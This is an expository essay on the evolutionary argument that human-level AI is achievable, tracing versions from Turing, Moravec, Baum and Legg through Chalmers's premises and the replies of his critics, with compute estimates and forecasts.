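# The evolutionary argument that human-level AI is achievable

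## What the argument claims

According to the evolutionary argument, engineers should be able to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) because natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Natural selection took some four billion years, but engineers can plan ahead, so they should need far less time. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, summarizes the argument this way: "intelligent humans with a plan should produce it much faster".

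Versions of this argument go back to the 1950s. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical paper on machines that surpass human intelligence, reduced it to two premises. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, split it into two versions, one about how hard the design problem is and one about rerunning evolution on fast computers. The words "blind" and "achievable" need care in any version because each can cover several claims.

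### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection happens wherever individuals in a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others because they survive or breed better in their environment. Those variants become more common with each generation, so new mutations arise in a population that already carries the earlier improvements. One can describe this as a search through possible organisms, judged by their reproductive success, which biologists call fitness.

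Evolution is blind in two respects. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and selection acts only on differences that matter at the time. A change that harms an animal today tends to disappear, even if it would have been the first half of a valuable organ. Darwin was speaking figuratively when he described selection in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* as "preserving and adding up all that is good", and he habitually wrote as if it were an intelligent agent, according to *Natural selection according to Darwin*. Even people can select blindly, as when a farmer who eats the worst animals and keeps the best changes the breed over the years without meaning to. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, a 2025 article on how designs can arise without a designer, quotes the remark that such unconscious selection "involves no goal-directed choices".

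Unlike evolution, an engineer can select directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that better information processing often uses more of an animal's energy or delays its maturity, and these disadvantages can outweigh the benefit of smarter behaviour. Much selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the long contest between immune systems and parasites.

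Although evolution is blind, it is not random, because chance has much less influence on which mutations last than on which arise. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, calculated how much difference this makes in a simple model. They treated a genome as a word of L letters, with K possible letters at each position and only one right word. Guessing whole words, and starting afresh after every failure, would take about K^L guesses. If each correct letter instead stays in place, much as selection preserves a favourable mutation, while the other positions go on changing, the right word appears after about K log L rounds.

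For a 20-letter word in a 26-letter alphabet, K^L is about 2 × 10^28, while K log L is about 78. K log L is so much smaller because all the positions improve at the same time. Each round, every wrong letter has a 1 in 26 chance of being corrected, so the number of wrong letters shrinks by about a twenty-sixth, and 78 rounds are enough to reduce 20 wrong letters to about one. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010), a Why Evolution Is True blog post about the paper, describes this as evolution working "in parallel rather than in series".

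Biologists describe selection as cumulative. When they find a complex adaptation, they infer that it arose through a long series of small improvements, each favoured when it appeared, rather than one large, lucky change. *The inclusive fitness controversy* traces this rule of inference through Darwin and the later theorists Fisher and Hamilton.

However, the model gives credit for each correct letter separately, and this simplification matters for the evolutionary argument. In real genomes, a mutation may help only if another mutation is already present, an interaction that geneticists call epistasis. Biologists often picture the problem as a landscape in which each possible genome is a place and its fitness is the height of the ground. On a smooth landscape with a single peak, selection climbs quickly, in the logarithmic time that Wilf and Ewens found. On a rugged one, the climb takes longer,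 according to *A critique of Chatterjee et al* (2014). The same paper describes the "no free lunch" theorems from machine learning, under which every search method does equally badly when averaged over all possible landscapes. Selection beats random guessing only because biological landscapes tend to be smooth enough.

Wilf and Ewens have a good answer to people who think evolution in general had too little time, but their result doesn't show whether the particular route to human intelligence was smooth. If that route was rugged, evolution's success on Earth may have owed a great deal to luck, which would make it weaker evidence about what engineers can expect.

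Shulman compares the engineers' search with evolution's in a set of lecture slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*. Evolution had large populations and a great many generations, in which random mutation could explore nearby improvements. People have theory, planning and foresight, but less time and fewer resources. Some things that are relatively hard for evolution are relatively easy for a modern civilisation, and Shulman's examples are fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission.

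*Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* raises the possibility that much human invention, from violins to medical cures to styles of high jumping, came out of a hit-or-miss process rather like selection. If so, foresight gives engineers a smaller advantage than the plain statement of the argument suggests. But engineers can still calculate whether a design will work before building it, accept a worse version for a while on the way to a better one, and choose their goal even when they proceed by trial and error.

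### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI here means, following Shulman and Bostrom, a machine that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest, judged by its behaviour. They included "exceed" because software was already superhuman in many fields when they wrote. A machine that reaches the human level in its weakest areas will therefore probably be far above it in others, except perhaps if it is a close copy of a human brain. Chalmers used a slightly different threshold, a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.

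The argument deliberately judges intelligence by behaviour, so a reader can accept all of it and remain undecided about whether any machine will ever have experiences. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could duplicate everything a person does and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on this. He stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, and observes that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The evolutionary record also bears most directly on behaviour, because natural selection could favour intelligence in our ancestors only through what it led them to do.

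### Four meanings of "achievable"

To call human-level AI achievable can mean any of the following:

1. **Possible in principle.** The laws of nature permit such a machine.
2. **Reachable by search.** Some process, such as natural selection, can arrive at the design without having to try every possibility.
3. **Reachable by engineers.** People can build the machine with the money, labour and computing power that they can actually assemble.
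4. **Reachable soon.** They can do it within some stated period.

Each claim includes the ones above it and adds a condition. The 20-letter word shows that a solution can exist and still be impractical to find. If a guess gets no credit until all 20 letters are right, no search will find the word in any reasonable time.

The toxin maitotoxin illustrates the difference between a thing being possible, evolution finding a way to make it, and people being able to build it. Maitotoxin is an extremely potent poison made by a species of single-celled marine plankton. Its molecule contains 32 rings joined together and is the largest known natural product apart from proteins and other chain-like molecules. Its existence shows that it is possible, and because a living organism makes it, an evolutionary search reached a way of making it. Neither fact shows that chemists can build it from simple ingredients.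 *A Behemoth from the Deep*, a 2022 student thesis, recounts that researchers first isolated the toxin in 1977 and worked out its structure in the 1990s. The chemist K. C. Nicolaou and colleagues then spent eight years building it piece by piece, until the funding ran out. Chemistry World reported this in *Chemistry's toughest total synthesis challenge put on hold by lack of funds*, and the synthesis remains unfinished.

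None of this, including the shortage of money, shows that chemists cannot make maitotoxin. They had made many of the fragments, and the thesis proposes a way to join them. But even when a molecule exists in nature and its structure is known, a capable group may be unable to make it on the budget it has.

Even when people succeed in reproducing something found in nature, it may take them a long time. In 2025, chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology synthesized verticillin A, a compound from a fungus, for the first time, more than 50 years after its discovery, MIT News reported. Chemists had found related compounds easier to make, although verticillin A differed from them by only a couple of atoms. The compound's existence and the progress on its near relatives would have been little help in predicting the date.

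"Soon" is also the vaguest of the four claims. Chalmers stipulated that "before long" meant within centuries, which he considered conservative, since many enthusiasts spoke of decades. The estimated date depends too on how the outcome is defined, even when the definitions sound similar. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from a 2023 survey of experts. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work.

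### What an existence proof establishes

An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing an example. The human brain is a physical object with human intelligence, so it refutes the claim that no arrangement of matter could have such abilities. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it.

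The comparison with birds is fair, and it also shows how much an existence proof leaves open. Birds did not help anyone design a petrol engine, and nobody could have predicted the date of the first aeroplane by watching them. Similarly, a brain shows what living cells can do, but it takes a further step to conclude that electronic hardware can do the same. One success also doesn't show how many failures there were, so human intelligence might arise on most planets with life or on almost none.

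The argument relies on how brains originated, not only on the fact that they exist. Evolution produced them without foresight, and Shulman infers from this an upper bound on difficulty. If evolution can produce a feature, producing it is at most as hard as it was for evolution. If intelligent search is also much faster than blind search, producing the feature should be considerably easier for engineers. Shulman adds that the speedup may vary between problems.

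The maitotoxin example is consistent with the bound, because eight years of work by one group of chemists is very little compared with the time evolution had. But it suggests that the bound can be too loose to be of much practical use. If evolution's search was vast, a task could be no harder than that search and still be far too expensive for anyone to attempt. The bound's usefulness therefore depends largely on how large the search was and how much of it engineers can skip.

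### Measuring the work

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that may have decimal places. In this report, FLOP means the total number of operations, while FLOPS means the number of operations per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^16 is two orders of magnitude more than 10^14.

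Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a human brain has just under 10^11 neurons and that simulating one neuron with an extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. Simulating the whole brain would therefore take about 10^14 FLOPS. Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so simulating one brain from birth to age thirty would take about 10^23 FLOP. The Japanese K computer, which they named as the most powerful in the world at the time, ran at 10^16 FLOPS and could have completed the simulation in 10^7 seconds, or roughly four months.

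The answer depends heavily on the neuron model. An electrically realistic model needs 1,200,000 FLOPS per neuron, about a thousand times more than the simpler model, and the same job would have taken the K computer about 380 years. Nobody knows how much of the extra detail matters for intelligence.

Both figures cover only the computation needed to run a brain whose design is already known. Evolution had to find that design, and the computation for that search includes what was done by the brains of all the animals that lived along the way.

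## Early versions, from Turing to Legg (1950 to 2008)

Early writers on this question had much rougher ideas of how much computation evolution's search had required, and Turing, the first of them, made no estimate. They still compared that search with the work of engineers, and most predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

### A search guided by an experimenter

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) came to the comparison while considering how to program a machine to play the imitation game, in which a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He guessed that the machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never had to discard anything. He thought a faster method was desirable.

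Turing proposed instead to write a program for a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be short. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so an experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this procedure to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

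Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival is a slow way to measure which variant is better, and an intelligent person can judge sooner. A person can also work out why a machine is failing and think of a change that would help, whereas natural selection depends on random mutations.

Both of Turing's reasons for expecting the search to be quicker than evolution are plausible, but neither establishes how much quicker it would be. Even a search a million times faster than four billion years of evolution would take four thousand years. Turing thought the task would be short because he assumed that a child's brain contains little mechanism, which he described as a hope.

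Turing expected machines to play the imitation game well by the end of the century. Electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought further engineering advances would probably be adequate, so the main problem was programming. He admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" and that the only way to settle the matter was to wait until the end of the century and run the test. He had already tried to teach one child machine, but said his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He seems to have chosen the fifty-year period first and then calculated that the programming would take sixty people that long.

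### Raw power

Turing used evolution as a model for how to search, and Hans Moravec, then at Stanford University, later used its success as evidence that building an intelligent machine was manageable. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), he pointed out that octopuses and squid had evolved large brains independently of vertebrates, starting from a common ancestor that had only a primitive net of nerves. He suggested that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, because it had evolved more than once.

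Evolution had also managed this with limited time and materials, and Moravec explained how. Trying every combination of parts takes an effort that grows exponentially with the number of parts, but building in stages takes much less. If a device has 30 parts and each comes in two forms, testing every combination would take about a billion trials. Settling the parts in three groups of ten would take about 3,000, plus a few more to fit the groups together, though the finished device would probably be less efficient than the best one possible. Life had developed in such stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals, and engineers can work the same way. As with the 20-letter word, the method reduces the effort only if one group can be judged before the others are finished.

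In a passage headed "Harangue", Moravec concluded that engineers should be confident of matching natural intelligence "in short order". *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) changed this to "in a time span similar to that of other technological accomplishments". It also states the general principle behind the argument: if something has evolved, then designing an equally good version is "not an impossibly difficult task", and if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature. Taken literally, the second half was false in 1978, when no laboratory could build a bacterium. The principle is more believable as a claim about what engineers can do eventually, but it then gives no estimate of when they will do it.

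Moravec's comparison with flight was mostly about engines. An aircraft with too little power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to get off the ground, he wrote, citing Samuel Langley's steam-powered machines, but with enough power even a shingle will fly. Engineers can best work out the finer points of aerodynamics after some experience with poor aeroplanes, and they surpassed the birds within a few decades of the first successes. Moravec thought computing power played the same role in AI as engines did in flight. In his view, researchers were looking for clever shortcuts, which might not exist, because their machines were too slow for simpler methods.

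He estimated in two ways how much too slow computers were. The first estimate started from the human visual system, which he reckoned performs 10,000 simple operations a second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, a computer common in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He then allowed a factor of ten for operations that a program could skip. The second estimate assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and again gave a gap of about a million.

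Moravec based the date on the price of hardware. The price of computing had fallen tenfold every five years. He expected mass production to cut it a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. By about 1986, he thought, a million dollars would buy machines equal to a human brain. At the old rate, the same money would by then have bought a tenth of the power he thought necessary.

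Within weeks somebody wrote a page of objections, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), which survives in the files of John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory. The writer shared Moravec's general optimism but doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. Moravec had claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems. The writer called this "simply false" and proposed a test. By Moravec's figures, an existing computer would need 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to do everything that the visual system does to one image. If researchers knew the method, they could run it at that speed and show that it worked.

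Moravec's 1978 essay contains a partial answer. He was programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles with a television camera. Each picture took several minutes to process, and he often needed tens of pictures to see the effect of a change to the program, so many of his ideas were impractical to try. Faster machines would let researchers find out which methods worked. This is a good reason to expect progress in AI to follow progress in hardware. But on this argument people still had to find the methods, and Moravec had no estimate of how long that would take.

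Moravec's later forecasts have the same gap. In *Mind Children* (1988), he put the brain at about 10^13 operations a second and expected supercomputers to reach this before 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 2012 the K computer was roughly a thousand times faster than that, but nobody had a human-level program to run on it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he forecast that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. He connected hardware with intelligence by adding the premise that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. This is a claim about the history of AI, and one can accept or reject it without any view about evolution.

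In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview, Moravec calculated that computer capacity had been growing about ten million times faster than the capacity of nervous systems did during our evolution. At that rate, computers would take about fifty years to match half a billion years of growth in nervous systems. The comparison covers only capacity and leaves out the search for a design that puts it to use.

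### Old skills and recent ones

Moravec also used the history of evolution to predict which abilities would be hardest to give a machine. By 1978, computers were in many ways better at algebra than most people experienced in it, and a chess program had won the Minnesota Open. Computers did worst at what people do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec explained this by the age of the skills. Natural selection has been refining perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing easy because large, highly developed parts of the brain do it unconsciously, and they find mathematics hard because the brain has had little time to adapt to it. An engineer starting from scratch should therefore find the old skills harder to reproduce than the recent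 ones. This pattern became known as Moravec's paradox, which the psychologist Steven Pinker summarized as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*).

The ranking helped Moravec answer colleagues who thought their computers were already fast enough and only the right ideas were missing. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that this view could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. He also turned the ranking into a rough timetable. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the day to the simpler invertebrates and thought that a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible.

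However, the age of a skill is an ambiguous measure of its difficulty. A skill that evolution has refined for a long time is probably very good by now, and therefore hard to match. But a skill may also have appeared late because it was hard to evolve, in which case abstract thought would be the hardest on the list. Moravec's order makes sense if reasoning was a small addition to brains that could already see and act. Even then, reasoning might be a small addition only for a machine that could also see and act.

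According to *Moravec's paradox*, computers in the 2020s were hundreds of millions of times faster than those of the 1970s, finally fast enough to begin handling perception, as Moravec had predicted. The article also reports no consensus on which tasks AI tends to do best, so his view that perception needed far more computing power has held up better than his ranking of tasks.

### The work stored in the genome

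If engineers have to match the results of all that refinement, the effort required depends on how much of it they must repeat. In *What Is Thought?* (2004), a book that treats the mind as an evolved computer program, the physicist Eric Baum was more cautious about this than Moravec. Shulman and Bostrom report his very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures had existed on Earth. They also cite an estimate that 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes, the simplest single-celled organisms, are alive today, so the bottom of Baum's range is too low if microbes count.

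Baum used the number to show what kind of search evolution could have been. Palermo (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes the calculation, which uses a middle figure of 10^35 creatures. Baum put the useful program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, out of at most 750 megabytes in the whole genome. Trying every program of n bits takes about 2^n trials, so 10^35 trials would be enough only for programs of little more than 100 bits, and evolution must have searched far more efficiently. Baum then imagined a method that finds the best program after only n^4 trials. For 80 million bits, this comes to between 10^31 and 10^32 trials, fewer than the 10^35 available to evolution.

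The n^4 method is hypothetical, and Palermo doubts that the analogy is exact, since evolution has no single best organism to find. Ants far outnumber people, for instance, so it is unclear which is fitter.

Turing hoped that the child program would be short and easy to write. Baum agreed that it was short, as a genome of 10 megabytes suggests, but he thought evolution had needed an enormous number of trials to find it, because a brief program that works in a great variety of situations has to capture the underlying structure of the world. On his account, evolution has therefore done most of the work before a child starts learning. When children learn a language, he argued, they mostly learn labels for mental modules that their genes already dispose them to build. If he was right, Turing's description of the child's brain as a notebook with little mechanism is true only of the mechanism's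 length.

Baum also thought that evolution had become better at searching over time. Some genes act as high-level instructions, such as one that in effect means "build an eye here". Once such genes existed, mutations could rearrange whole working parts of an animal. Sexual reproduction also sped up the search. This makes natural selection a stronger competitor than in Turing's description, where changes were simply random.

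Baum's attempts to evolve intelligent programs gave mixed results. *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (Hoare, 2004), a review of Baum's book by the computer scientist Tony Hoare, describes two experiments with a puzzle in which a program moves coloured blocks between columns to match a given pattern. In the first, the programs that did best on small examples bred for millions of generations, with occasional mutations. The experiment failed completely, and selection removed any signs of intelligence that appeared.

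In the second experiment, Baum set up an economy in which a thousand simple programs bid simulated money for the right to make the next move. The program that completed the pattern received a large payment. Bankrupt programs disappeared and rich ones multiplied. After a few hundred thousand training examples, the population could solve puzzles with hundreds of blocks. But Baum had supplied a function that counted how many blocks were already in the right place, and without a similar hint, the same method did poorly on Rubik's cube. The successful run depended a good deal on what Baum already knew about the puzzle. This supports Turing's view that an experimenter can improve on blind selection, but it also suggests that the experimenter has to understand the problem quite well.

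Baum wrote that evolution had "vastly more computational resources than we do", but he ended the book hopefully. He said that better methods, head starts of this kind and faster computers "could well produce thinking machines", though he gave no date.

Baum (2008) was blunter in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, calling direct attempts to simulate evolution "hopeless". He now cited a figure of 10^44 creatures, and added that each had interacted with the world and would take a lot of computation to simulate. He thought it equally hopeless to write the program by hand, partly because finding such compact programs is NP-hard (no known method can solve such problems quickly in every case). He proposed a compromise in which people would divide the work into small problems and a computer would search for code to solve each one.

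The argument from NP-hardness cannot by itself show that engineers will fail, since NP-hardness did not prevent evolution from producing people. The argument concerns finding the best possible program in the worst case, and evolution needed only one that was good enough. Palermo similarly suggests that simple hill climbing, which keeps each small improvement, may be sufficient if the program need not be the best.

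### How much engineers can skip

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on the theory of ideally intelligent agents (Legg 2008). According to Shulman and Bostrom, Legg accepted that evolution's full computing resources were far out of reach but thought people could repeat the relevant progress in much less time and with much less computation.

One of his reasons was that nervous systems are less than a billion years old. If the main ideas needed for AI lie in their structure, engineers can ignore most of the history of life and nearly all of Baum's creatures. The 1976 comments on Moravec's essay had already included the observation that evolution apparently spent most of its time at the lower levels, perhaps even before sexual reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom give about 10^19 insects alive today, so counting insects instead of prokaryotes lowers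 the population by more than eleven orders of magnitude. The computation falls by less, because testing an animal's brain takes much more computation than testing a microbe.

Legg's other reason was that engineers, unlike natural selection, can aim directly at intelligence. They could score programs on tests where each small gain in ability raises the score slightly, so that selection could improve the programs gradually.

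Baum's work gives some grounds for doubting both savings. He argued that the genome's organisation, which began to develop before there were any brains, was valuable because it made later mutations more likely to produce something useful. Engineers who start from the first neurons would need a substitute. Programming languages may be one, since they also let people rearrange whole working parts, but nobody has shown that they work as well. Baum's first experiment tested programs directly, selecting them for their performance on a graded series of puzzles, and it did not produce intelligence. Tests that reward each small improvement may be possible, though people would have to design them.

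Legg's date had a different basis. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a 2009 post on his blog, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. He gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average of his estimates. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009), a blog post about the forecast, adds that Legg's 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036 and that he began by predicting that computers capable of 10^18 FLOPS would be commonplace by 2020. In 2022, Frontier, in the United States, became the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard benchmark. Legg also guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to fill the role of the cortex, the outer layer of the brain.

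These were judgments about computers and machine learning, and Legg could have made them without considering evolution. His evolutionary reasons suggest the search would take much less computation than Baum's totals imply. But they don't establish how much less, so they could not show that anyone would have enough computing power for it by 2025.

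## Chalmers's argument and the replies of 2010 to 2012

Moravec and Legg mixed their evolutionary reasoning with forecasts about computers. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote the reasoning out as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, which could do the same in turn. Chalmers defended this idea, often called the singularity. The first step in his argument is the claim that there will be human-level AI. He gave two arguments for that claim, one from the possibility of copying the brain and one from evolution.

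### The two premises

The evolutionary argument has these premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce human-level AI before long.

It follows that people will produce human-level AI before long, unless a defeater prevents it. Chalmers used this term for anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. Lacking the ability itself doesn't count. Chalmers admitted that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of ability, which leaves a gap in the argument. If human-level AI turned out to cost more than anyone could pay, people could disagree about whether the second premise was false or a defeater had intervened.

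Chalmers supported the second premise with the usual contrast between blind evolution and people who can plan. Planning is a reason to expect some speedup, but "before long" requires a very large one. Fitting four billion years of evolution into four centuries would require progress ten million times faster. Chalmers did not calculate this or try to show that foresight could produce such a large speedup. He claimed only that the argument makes a prima facie case, one that stands until somebody finds a good reason against it.

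### "Mechanically and nonmiraculously"

Chalmers expected critics to say that evolution had advantages that engineers will lack. It might have had help from a superintelligent being or some other nonmechanical process, or it might have needed an enormously complex history or an enormous amount of luck. Someone who believes any of these things can accept the first premise, since evolution did produce us, and reject the second.

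He therefore suggested adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The second premise then covers only the case in which evolution had no special help, which makes it easier to accept. Someone who thinks God guided evolution must now reject the first premise instead. The change gives no new reason to believe the conclusion, but it moves the dispute about miracles to the premise about what happened in the past, where it belongs.

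The new wording also makes the first premise harder to establish. Chalmers counted extraordinary luck as a kind of miracle, so the premise now includes a claim about how likely human intelligence was to evolve. Fossils and genes show that it did evolve, but they are less direct evidence that it was likely to. Any species able to ask how likely this was would find that its own intelligence had evolved, even if the chance had been very small.

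The rewording does not answer the objection from complexity. Chalmers listed the people who would deny the reworded first premise, and he was right to leave out those who think the history was too complex to duplicate. A process can be entirely mechanical and free of miracles and still be too long and complex for anyone to repeat. A critic who thinks evolution was such a process can accept the first premise and still reject the second.

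### Chalmers's dates

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries, which allowed far more time than the forecasts he cited. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers thought it somewhat more likely than not that human-level AI would exist before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, or by about 2040.

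Chalmers disagreed with Moravec about the cause of the delay. He thought the main bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide. He also thought the record of failed AI predictions should make people more cautious, since many of them had seemed reasonable at the time.

His dates now look too late. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes, concluding that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous). If they are right, human-level AI arrived within sixteen years of Chalmers's 2010 paper. Their standard is arguably lower than matching people in virtually all cognitive domains, but Chalmers's own threshold was only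 the intelligence of an average human. An early arrival would not undermine his argument, which sets only an outer limit of centuries, but it would show that he had underestimated how quickly people could find the algorithms.

### The argument from emulation

Chalmers's other argument for human-level AI has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
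3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Emulating a brain, in this sense, means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. Chalmers called the brain a machine because, like every other organ, it appears to consist of parts that obey laws and interact lawfully. To support the second premise, he argued that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as one likes, and he pointed to the steady progress of biology. The third premise is nearly true by definition if one judges intelligence by behaviour.

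This argument starts from the finished brain and does not depend on how the brain came about, which is the starting point of the evolutionary argument. Engineers could act on the evolutionary argument without knowing how brains work. Both arguments assume that the brain is mechanical, and several of the objections are to that assumption.

### Is the mind more than a computer?

The Journal of Consciousness Studies published 26 responses to Chalmers's paper, and he answered them in 2012. By his count, about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical, but only three of those dealt with his arguments in detail.

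The most radical objection is that something nonphysical helps to control the brain, as Descartes believed. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, the view that it is not physical. But he found little evidence for the stronger claim that nonphysical processes affect behaviour in a way that nobody could reproduce, though he did not consider the matter entirely settled. If the stronger claim were true, human-level AI might be impossible, and both of his arguments would fail.

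Other critics accept that the brain is physical but deny that any computer could match it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas appealed to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. He thought people can recognize such a truth where a given machine cannot, and concluded that no machine is their equal. The physicist Roger Penrose drew a similar conclusion and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thinking does not consist of following rules for manipulating symbols.

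Chalmers thinks these arguments fail, but his main reply is that even if they succeeded, they would not rule out human-level AI, because it does not have to be a conventional computer program. If the brain uses special quantum processes, engineers could build a device that uses them too. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work by mechanical processes below the level of symbols, such as those in networks of simple connected units, and people can build systems that use such processes as well.

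Evolution gives this reply some extra support, because whatever physical process the brain uses, mutation and selection found it without any knowledge of physics. But if Penrose were right, nobody could produce human-level AI by rerunning evolution in ordinary software, and Moravec's estimates of the necessary computing power would not apply. Engineers would have to discover the relevant physics and then invent hardware that used it. That might still be possible within centuries, but the history of computing would no longer be a reason to expect it.

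The logician Selmer Bringsjord made the objection more formal. He put ordinary computers in one class and people in a higher class, able to do things no ordinary computer can, and argued that AI could never leave the lower class. Chalmers saw little reason to place people in the higher class. If they do belong there, he replied, nature must contain noncomputational processes that put them there, and an artificial system could use those processes too. He added that intelligence can vary enormously within a single class, since mice and Einstein would both be in the lower class if people are.

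Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour, which lets him set aside Searle's and Block's doubts about machine minds. In the *Introduction* to the symposium, Awret (2012) reports a related worry from the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, whose view is that the brain is noncomputational and that consciousness is crucial for understanding, values and wisdom.

Chalmers answered that the argument still works if one replaces "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout. This seems right for the first premise, since evolution certainly produced creatures that understand things, but it is less convincing for the second. Every creature that evolved understanding is made of living cells, and Greenfield or Searle could say that the cells are essential, in which case engineers might need to work with living tissue. The argument is stronger when it is only about behaviour.

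### A history too complex to repeat

Arkady Plotnitsky, a philosopher and cultural theorist, questioned both the emulation argument and the evolutionary argument because of the complexity involved. According to Awret, Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as Chalmers supposed. Emulating the brain may take far longer than Chalmers allowed if the brain is complex enough, and artificial evolution may not be achievable if evolution needed enough complexity.

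Chalmers replied with a rough timetable for brain emulation, which he acknowledged was guesswork. He expected people to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters in the brain's structure, and a third for its body and surroundings.

Chalmers found the evolutionary case harder because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. But he argued that engineers need not reproduce that history. They need only a process that also produces an intelligent system, and it can take a quite different route. He had no proof that such a route exists, but he said he would be surprised if intelligence required more complexity than people could supply within centuries. He also noted that artificial evolution had already produced some strong results after a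 few decades.

This reply is stronger if many different histories could have led to intelligence, because engineers could then look for a short route. If nearly all histories fail, and ours succeeded because of a particular sequence of rivals, climates and accidents, engineers may have to reproduce much of that sequence. We can't tell which is true from our own history, because it is a single success. Baum's block puzzles, where the successful program depended on a hint from the experimenter, suggest that a shorter route may require someone who already understands the problem.

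The environment in which evolution occurs may matter as much as the sequence of events. On the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), a critic complained that Chalmers, in a talk on the singularity, had failed to distinguish natural selection, artificial selection and evolution inside a virtual world. These do differ, since natural selection took place in a physical world that nobody had to program, whereas a simulated creature can adapt only to what the programmers have put in. Shulman and Bostrom thought it unlikely that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely copy nature. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving might well be more efficient. This is plausible, although the designers would have to know which problems to include.

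Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith give a more recent version of the complexity objection in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Simon (2023) explains in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, they argue that the brain is a complex system, like the weather. It is chaotic, needs a constant supply of energy, and has parts and boundaries that change over time. Mathematical models of such systems are never accurate enough for long-term prediction. AI systems are mathematical models, so on their view AI cannot copy the brain or cope with a complex world as people do.

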